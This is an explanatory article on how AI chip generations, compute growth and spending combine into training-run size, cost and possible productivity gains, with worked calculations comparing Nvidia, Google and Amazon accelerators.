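# How compute growth and chip generations drive AI capability and productivity

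## AI compute and what is meant by a hardware cycle

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical systems behind chatbots and image generators. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers have improved their models partly by using more compute for each new one, and the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and the data centres that house them. Whether that spending raises the productivity of workers, and eventually of whole economies, depends on several intermediate steps. Engineers and investors use the word "cycle" for three different things in AI hardware.

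### What an AI chip does

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the result comes from multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. The entries don't depend on one another, so a processor with many arithmetic units can compute them at the same time. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, has comparatively few cores and suits programs that take many different steps in sequence. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores that carry out the same instruction on different data, a design first developed for drawing images.

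Newer chips have circuits built for matrix multiplication. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tensor Core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. The result has 16 entries, and each needs four multiplications and four additions, so the unit completed 64 multiply-and-add pairs per tick. An ordinary GPU core completes one.

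### From Moore's law to specialised chips

Specialised designs had limited appeal while general-purpose processors were improving quickly. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. This trend became known as Moore's law. Under a related trend called Dennard scaling, a transistor's power use fell in proportion to its area, so manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter.

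Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers could still add transistors, but they could no longer raise clock speeds much, and existing software stopped speeding up automatically with each new processor. The extra transistors now improved performance mainly in chips designed to do many calculations at once or to do one kind of calculation efficiently.

GPUs offered both. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate circuits for different graphics tasks with a pool of uniform cores that could do a wider range of work. In 2016 it added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but take half the memory, and a year later it added the Tensor Core. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit computing rate of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, faster than Moore's law. The rate for 64-bit numbers, which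 scientific simulations often need and neural networks do not, took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. Part of the progress in AI chips therefore came from favouring the arithmetic that AI uses. Few gains of this kind remain. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further.

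The newer gains also require more money and power than the older ones did. In the heyday of Moore's law, buyers got faster CPUs without a matching rise in price or power. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, a top GPU of 2025, draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the best server and workstation CPUs from Intel and AMD and costs almost five times as much.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

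Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Developers pay for a training run once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model. Training, inference and research all need AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides developers' chip use into experiments, training and running models for products.

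Language models process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. A model normally produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse, and some papers add to the confusion by using the petaflop/s-day. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that this unit is also a quantity of operations, equal to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for one day, or 8.64×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

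Four numbers give the compute of a training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because faults interrupt the run. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical reference page, lists its peak at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Assume 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds:

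100,000 × 9.89×10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776×10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4, which used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The cluster in the example would need about 146 days to match it. The cluster's 90-day total depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. It drops to 2.3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 30% utilisation, and it doubles with 8-bit numbers because the H100's peak rate doubles.

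Data centres hold chips of different makes and ages, so a count of chips is a poor measure of their capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is the number of chips multiplied by the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations and divided by the H100's peak rate. Both rates are "dense", meaning they exclude the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the much older TPU v3 a value of 0.062, so about sixteen of them equal one H100.

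Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on specification sheets. The error can be large for inference, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. In a November 2026 estimate listed among Epoch AI's *AI chips* research, Jason Li accounted for both factors and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

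### The size of the build-out

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard on 5 November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100e. If a single run could use the whole site at 40% utilisation, the 90-day run in the example would take six days. In August 2024 the largest known site had about 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's figures for individual sites, so the record rose nearly nineteenfold in a little over two years. Larger sites may exist, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covers only 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

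Chip sales across the industry show a similar trend. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative computing power sold at more than 15 million H100e. Colossus 2 alone has about a tenth of that capacity.

### Three meanings of "cycle"

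To a chip designer, a hardware cycle is the release of a new generation of chips. Nvidia released its Hopper family in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Between generations it sells upgraded versions, such as the H200 and the B300, which differ from their predecessors largely in having more memory. Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera* reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised an "annual cadence" of new platforms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and the Feynman family for 2028. Buyers can thus expect an improved product about every year and a new design about every two years.

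To the owner of a data centre, a hardware cycle may mean replacing old chips with new ones, which is slower. Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older chips stay in wide use for other work after frontier training moves to newer ones, and how long they physically last is disputed. Much of the replacement comes from adding new chips rather than removing old ones. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia's chips found that older generations tend to fall below half of total computing power about four years after their introduction, because the stock of newer chips grows so fast.

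Investors usually use "hardware cycle" to mean the spending boom that began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to its present pace. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 and came to nearly $500 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest quarter's spending exceeded the cash from their operations by $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft's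 operating cash covered its own spending.

The question of how long the compute cycle will last is about this investment boom. If the boom ended, Nvidia could keep releasing new designs and data centres would keep replacing old chips, but the world's total compute would grow more slowly.

Quarterly figures can mislead anyone who confuses the boom with the release schedule. Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales up to mid-2026 found some signs, though not statistically significant ones, that growth was slowing further. The group noted that these might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin products in the next quarter, and its data-centre revenue was 110% higher than a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).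 Revenue doesn't measure computing power, but the jump fits a pause between products better than the end of a boom.

### From chips to national productivity

The argument that compute drives productivity has several steps. Chip makers sell more computing power each year, partly because they ship more chips and partly because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. Developers put some of that power into larger training runs, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More training compute helps produce more capable models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Workers and companies use the more capable models to finish tasks sooner or take on tasks they could not do before. If this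 happens widely enough, a country's output per hour worked rises.

The links in this chain grow at different rates, and some are measured in different units, so the fivefold growth of training compute can't be converted directly into an economic result. Some of the gain is also lost at each link. Much of the compute never reaches a frontier training run, because most of it is used outside the frontier labs (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*) and the labs need part of their own share for research and for serving customers. A leading lab's compute can still grow faster than the world's total for a time. OpenAI's grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A model can also score higher on tests without becoming equally more useful in an office, and a worker may spend part of the time it saves checking its output. The remaining hours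 raise measured productivity only if the worker or the employer turns them into more output or fewer paid hours.

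## What a new chip generation changes and what a dollar of chips buys

Each new generation of AI chips is faster than the last, but each chip usually costs more and draws more power. Buyers gain when speed rises faster than price and power use. How much they gain depends on the calculations they run, because recent designs have sped up some kinds of arithmetic far more than others.

### Six Nvidia chips compared

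The table lists Nvidia's main data-centre chips from 2016 to 2026. GB200 and GB300 are modules that combine Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, and the figures are per GPU. All computing rates are dense peak rates, in trillions of operations per second.

| | P100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Transistors (billion) | 15 | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
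| 16-bit rate | 19 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point rate | – | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point rate | – | – | – | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 80 | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 250 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Price (2025 dollars) | ~7,700 | ~13,000 | 26,000 | ~37,000 | ~42,000 | – |

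The H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The other prices follow from the group's price-performance ratios and the chips' peak rates.

### Transistors and number formats

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explain how Rubin reaches 3.5 times GB200's 4-bit rate. Nvidia raised the number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which it groups a GPU's cores, from 160 to 224, or 1.4 times. It doubled the number of 4-bit and 8-bit operations that the Tensor Cores in each block complete per tick of the clock. It also raised the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz, or 1.25 times. Multiplying these factors gives the whole gain:

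1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

The transistor count rose by only about 60%. Growth in transistors and clock speed alone would have doubled the computing rate. The rest of the gain came from a design that does more low-precision arithmetic per transistor.

Adding transistors has also become harder. Chip makers can print circuits on only so much silicon at once, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. Nvidia's dies have approached that limit, so since Blackwell it has joined two dies in one package. Rubin also has two dies of nearly the maximum size, and Nvidia has moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto smaller pieces of silicon beside them. A package with two large dies needs more silicon and power, which helps explain why prices and power ratings have risen.

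Halving the bits used for each number usually doubles a chip's computing rate, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplying circuits and take less time to move. Rubin breaks this pattern because Nvidia widened its Tensor Cores only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Its 16-bit rate is 1.6 times GB200's, so a developer who still trains with 16-bit numbers gets less than half the advertised speed-up.

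Comparing chips across number formats can exaggerate progress. "Huang's law", a popular claim about how fast Nvidia's GPUs improve, compares the 16-bit speeds of older chips with the 4-bit speeds of newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this nearly doubles the apparent growth rate.

Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference on Rubin, compared with a dense rate of 35,000 trillion. The chip can reach the higher rate only by finding zeros in the data and skipping them. Earlier Nvidia chips could skip zeros only if programmers forced half of the values to zero in a fixed pattern, and few did because it made models less accurate. Rubin skips the zeros that occur naturally, which preserves accuracy, but the speed-up depends on how many there are. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the feature will work well.

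### Memory, links and racks

A chip can only use its arithmetic units if data reaches them in time. Since the P100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The P100 could read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the rate of the best data-centre GPU in Nvidia's previous generation.

Memory has still improved more slowly than computing speed. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year since 2007, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing rate grew 68.7% a year, while memory bandwidth grew 29.6% and memory size 29.8%. An H100 can read about 1.7 bytes from memory for every thousand 8-bit operations it can perform, while a Rubin GPU can read about 1.1, despite its faster memory. Programs that read a lot of data for each calculation can therefore use less of Rubin's extra computing power.

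Memory was also the part of Rubin's design that changed most before release. Nvidia first planned a bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second, then raised the target to 22 to keep up with AMD's MI450. Tom's Hardware reported the higher figure when Nvidia launched the platform in January 2026. Memory suppliers had trouble reaching that speed, and Chu and colleagues expected the first chips to run at about 20. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2, 13% below the January figure.

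Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips must also exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's fastest connection for this is NVLink. Earlier Nvidia servers typically used it to connect eight GPUs, while the NVL72 rack, introduced with Blackwell, connects 72. A model can run across the whole rack almost as if it were one very large chip.

Wiring a rack this way is difficult. The Blackwell version has about 5,000 copper cables at the back, and some of them fail. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled the bandwidth of these links without adding cables. It sends signals in both directions over the same wire, and each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives. Nvidia also removed the cables from inside the trays that hold the GPUs, which it says cut each tray's assembly time from two hours to five minutes.

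Better links affect how much work a large group of chips gets done, though they don't raise each chip's peak rate. MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, 256 Rubin GPUs needed 16.12 minutes for the benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China. Four times as many GPUs needed 4.14 minutes, so the speed-up was 97% of a perfect fourfold gain. Gains shrink in larger clusters. On GB300, going from 1,024 to 10,240 GPUs cut the time from 8.03 to 1.38 minutes, so ten times the chips gave 5.8 times the speed.

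### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialised than GPUs. Most of their computing power comes from large grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly from one unit to the next, which reduces how often the chip must access memory. They have fewer of the flexible cores that let a GPU run many other kinds of program.

Google was also connecting TPUs across whole racks before Nvidia did with GB200. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, Google reported 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 of its Ironwood (TPUv7) chips. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took 1.70 minutes on 8,192 Ironwood chips and 1.53 minutes on the same number of GB300s.

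Nvidia sells chips to other companies at a high margin, while Google and Amazon have mostly kept theirs in their own data centres, to use or rent out. Google and Amazon pay manufacturing partners to produce their chips, so the chips look cheap in price-performance comparisons.

### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more performance each year covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the group added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total spending on them:

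performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

A popular chip therefore counts for more than a rare one. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars, and performance is a bit-weighted rate:

performance = peak operations per second × bits per number

The weighting removes the gain that comes only from using numbers with fewer bits. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and multiplying by the number of bits gives about 15,800 trillion in both cases. The GB300's 4-bit rate is about 800 times the P100's 16-bit rate, but each number has a quarter of the bits, so the bit-weighted gain is about 200 times. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so it provides about 37 times as much bit-weighted performance per dollar.

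The measure still rises when a designer speeds up one number format more than the others. GB300 has the same 16-bit rate as GB200 but a 50% higher 4-bit rate, and its 200-fold gain over the P100 is based on the 4-bit rate. Buyers who don't use 4-bit numbers get none of the improvement over GB200. The problem will be larger with Rubin, whose bit-weighted rate is 140,000 trillion with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers but 64,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

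### A worked example

Epoch AI expresses each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying this ratio by spending on that chip gives the performance bought, and dividing total performance by total spending gives the quarter's average performance per dollar.

| Quarter | Chip | Spending (billion dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Performance bought |
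|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| | **Total or average** | **3.78** | **0.92** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
| | TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
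| | **Total or average** | **60.12** | **2.32** | **139.77** |

The average rose by a factor of 2.53 in 11 quarters, or about 40% a year (2.53<sup>1/2.75</sup> ≈ 1.40, since 11 quarters is 2.75 years).

Epoch AI's figure is higher because it comes from a trend fitted to all 12 quarters, while the calculation above uses only two. Repeating the fit with the published data gives a line that rises from about 0.71 to 2.14, or 49% a year. The first quarter lies well above this line. Nearly a third of spending that quarter went to chips in the "other" group, which offered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's. The average fell to 0.87 in the next quarter as H100 sales rose sharply. From that quarter to the end of 2025, the average grew 48% a year.

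### Why the gains come in steps

Average performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. The average rises quickly only when buyers switch to a better chip, because a given chip's performance per dollar changes slowly once it is on sale. The H100's ratio rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in almost three years, because of general inflation and a fall in its estimated price from $30,000 to $26,000.

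In the third quarter of 2024, 71% of the spending in the data still went to the H100 and H200. Blackwell's share was 20% in the following quarter, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year. The average more than doubled between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, then rose only about 2% in the final quarter, when most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

The data thus cover only one complete change of generation, so 49% is an uncertain estimate of the long-run rate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. The longer series from Del Sozzo and colleagues, which covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, shows a similar pace. Without adjustment for inflation, the 16-bit rate per dollar grew 40.8% a year in that series and 45% a year in Epoch AI's.

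### How prices affect the comparison

Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay. This affects comparisons between the companies much more than it affects the trend. For the Nvidia chips named in the worked example, the average rises from 0.75 to 2.13, or 46% a year.

Profit margins can have a large effect on comparisons between companies' chips. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so its costs were about a quarter of its revenue. If GB300 has the same margin, its performance per dollar of cost is about 9 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 5.88 for Google's older TPU v6e. Much of the apparent advantage of Google's chip may therefore come from Nvidia's profit margin.

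Higher prices also offset part of each generation's performance gain. GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's bit-weighted rate but costs about 1.4 times as much, so a dollar buys only 1.76 times as much performance. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or module, but buyers must also pay for servers and networking. An earlier Epoch AI method included more of those costs by dividing the price of an eight-GPU server by eight.

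### Energy efficiency

The rated power of GPUs has risen more slowly than their price. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that launch prices for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year grew 22.7% a year, while rated power grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025. The 16-bit computing rate per watt grew 55.4% a year.

The latest chips don't continue this trend with 16-bit numbers. Dividing the peak rates in the first table by maximum power gives 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt for the H100, 2.1 for GB200, 1.8 for GB300 and 1.7 for Rubin. With 8-bit numbers, the figures are 2.8, 4.2, 3.6 and 7.6. Rubin is about twice as efficient as GB300 with 8-bit numbers but no more efficient with 16-bit ones.

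Owners can improve on these figures by running chips below their maximum power. Rubin has a second standard setting of 1,800 watts, which Nvidia believes gives the best performance per watt. Chu and colleagues report that the 2,300-watt setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which allows 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else, including CPUs, networking and cooling.

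### Nvidia's claims for Rubin and the measurements so far

Nvidia claims that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train some models and produces tokens at a tenth of the cost. The training claim is a projection for training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in one month. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. The cost claim is for running the model Kimi-K2-Thinking with long inputs and fast responses.

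To replace four GB200s, a Rubin GPU would have to train a model about four times as fast. The cloud company CoreWeave ran MLPerf Training on both chips and measured smaller gains. With 256 GPUs, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as GB200. With 72 GPUs, it trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 1.9 times as fast. These results don't rule out a fourfold gain, because Nvidia's projection is for a model about 15 times as large as DeepSeek-V3, for which Rubin's faster links may matter more.

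The gains over GB300, the newer Blackwell version, are smaller still. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast per GPU across the seven MLPerf Training benchmarks. Its rated speed is 2.3 times that of GB300 with 4-bit numbers and 3.5 times with 8-bit numbers. Some of the gap between rated and measured speed may disappear as programmers learn to use the new chip. Hardwareluxx reports that better software alone raised the training speed of existing Nvidia hardware by 20% to 85% in the same MLPerf round.

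Peak rates can also mislead when comparing different companies' chips. One GB300 has about 1.6 times the bit-weighted rate of an Ironwood chip, yet 8,192 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 only 11% faster than 8,192 Ironwood chips. Inference can even cost more per token on a more capable rack. In one test with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put the cost per token on GB200 racks at 2.75 times that on servers with the B200, another Blackwell GPU.

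The evidence on Rubin's token costs is less direct, because the main benchmarks measure throughput per GPU or per watt. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* cites Nvidia's figure that Rubin delivers 2.5 to 3.7 times GB300's performance. Rubin's maximum power is about 1.6 times as high, so its performance per watt of rated power is roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times GB300's. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, tests AI agents on long tasks. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a provisional gain of more than ten times in throughput per watt at the same minimum response speed. Across three models, NVIDIA (2026) found that throughput per kilowatt rose 5 to 10 times, and that responses were 3 to 5 times as fast with the same number of simultaneous requests.

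Nvidia's other claims vary even more. Early in the year, it promised three times GB300's performance per watt. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* put the gain at up to 30 times for one model, and at a later conference the company claimed 67 times the throughput for agents. Differences in the type of work and the required response speed probably explain most of this range. A tenfold fall in token costs is plausible for some agent workloads, but the benchmarks don't support applying it to inference in general.

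### Rubin shipments in late 2026

Nvidia shipped its first Rubin racks in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and Microsoft was the first to put them into commercial use. By then every major cloud company had placed orders. Rubin sales of nearly $20 billion made up about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia said its largest customers got the systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks had taken.

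Tom's Hardware estimates that a rack costs $5 million to $7.8 million. If Nvidia sold only complete racks, its Rubin revenue that quarter would correspond to 183,500 to 286,100 GPUs, or about 1.6 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

These prices also give a first indication of how much Rubin might raise performance per dollar. They work out to $69,000 to $108,000 for each GPU and its share of the rack, which puts Rubin between 2.1 and 3.3 on Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar scale, compared with 2.33 for GB300. The comparison understates Rubin's advantage because GB300's price excludes the rest of the rack. Even so, if Rubin's true price is near the top of the range, it could improve performance per dollar much less than Blackwell did.

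The average will rise only as Rubin's share of spending grows. Blackwell went from 20% to 60% of chip spending in two quarters. At a similar pace, Rubin would make up most of Nvidia's data-centre sales by the spring of 2027.

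## How chips, time and money combine into a training run

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have improved. Developers got the rest of the growth by using more chips in each run and running them for longer, so the cost of a run has also risen steeply.

### How the factors multiply

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak rate, their utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated how fast three of these factors have grown since 2018 among the ten largest models of each period.

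| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Peak rate per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

Together, larger clusters, longer runs and faster chips multiply training compute by about 3.6 a year. Utilisation also rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had an estimate, which brings the product to 4.0. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute is 4.2 times a year. The numbers don't match exactly because developers often disclose one factor and not the others, so each row of the table covers a different set of models. On a logarithmic scale, larger clusters account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

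The fivefold figure covers a narrower group, the five largest language models at any time since 2020, and its 90% confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold. Run length in this group grew more slowly, by about 1.4 times a year. If peak rates and utilisation grew as they did in the wider group, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.3 times a year:

2.3 × 1.4 × 1.41 × 1.1 ≈ 5

Two models show how much clusters and run times have grown. Google researchers trained the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. Meta's run used roughly 2,000 times as many chips for 120 times as long, or 240,000 times as much chip time. Its chips were also much faster.

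### How well the compute of a run is known

Many developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades its estimates by confidence: the best should be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, weaker ones within a factor of 10, and speculative ones within a factor of 30. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it searched partly for models that scored as well on benchmarks as those known to exceed the threshold. Entries found this way are poor evidence that more compute leads to higher scores, because the scores helped to select them.

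Growth rates are more reliable than single entries. If an estimate at one end of a five-year series is wrong by a factor of 3, the yearly growth factor is off by a factor of only 3<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 1.25. A true yearly growth factor of 5 could then be estimated as anything from 4 to 6.2.

Recent growth is harder to confirm. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3.1×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much in July 2025, so the compute grew 4.2 times a year. If the record had then grown fivefold in a year, it would have reached 2.5×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI had identified no run larger than Grok 4's by then. Developers may have kept larger runs secret or used their additional compute for other purposes.

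### What training runs cost

Most estimates of training cost are amortised, meaning they charge a run only for the part of the chips' useful life that it uses. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the largest items were AI chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server components made up 15–22% of the cost, the network between servers 9–13% and energy 2–6%.

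Epoch AI now estimates that cost grows 3.5 times a year. If compute grows 5 times a year, compute per dollar grows 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43 times, close to the 1.49 that the group measured for chip sales. The agreement is loose, because the interval of 4 to 6 for compute growth gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for growth in compute per dollar.

Company budgets have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen more slowly, only about tenfold since GPT-4, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised it about 65-fold. The database has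 cost estimates for only some models, so secrecy may explain part of the gap.

### The same run on two generations of chips

The cost of a run follows from its size, the speed the chips achieve in practice and the price of an hour on one chip:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s achieved per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This example uses a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's *Performance*, which lists measurements for training Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit numbers. The prices are what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip. The H100 and GB200 prices are as of July 2026 and come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. The GB300 price comes from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*.

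| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved (trillion FLOP/s) | 822 | 2,129 | 2,646 |
| Utilisation | 42% | 43% | 53% |
| Chip-hours needed (million) | 169 | 65 | 52 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.17 | $1.86 | $2.31 |
| Cost of the run (million) | $198 | $121 | $121 |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 78,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 |

Moving from Hopper to Blackwell saves 39%, so a dollar buys 1.6 times as much training. Moving from the GB200 to the GB300 saves nothing with 8-bit numbers, because the GB300 is 1.24 times as fast and costs 1.24 times as much per hour. With 4-bit numbers, the run would cost about $90 million on either Blackwell chip, provided the lower precision didn't harm the model.

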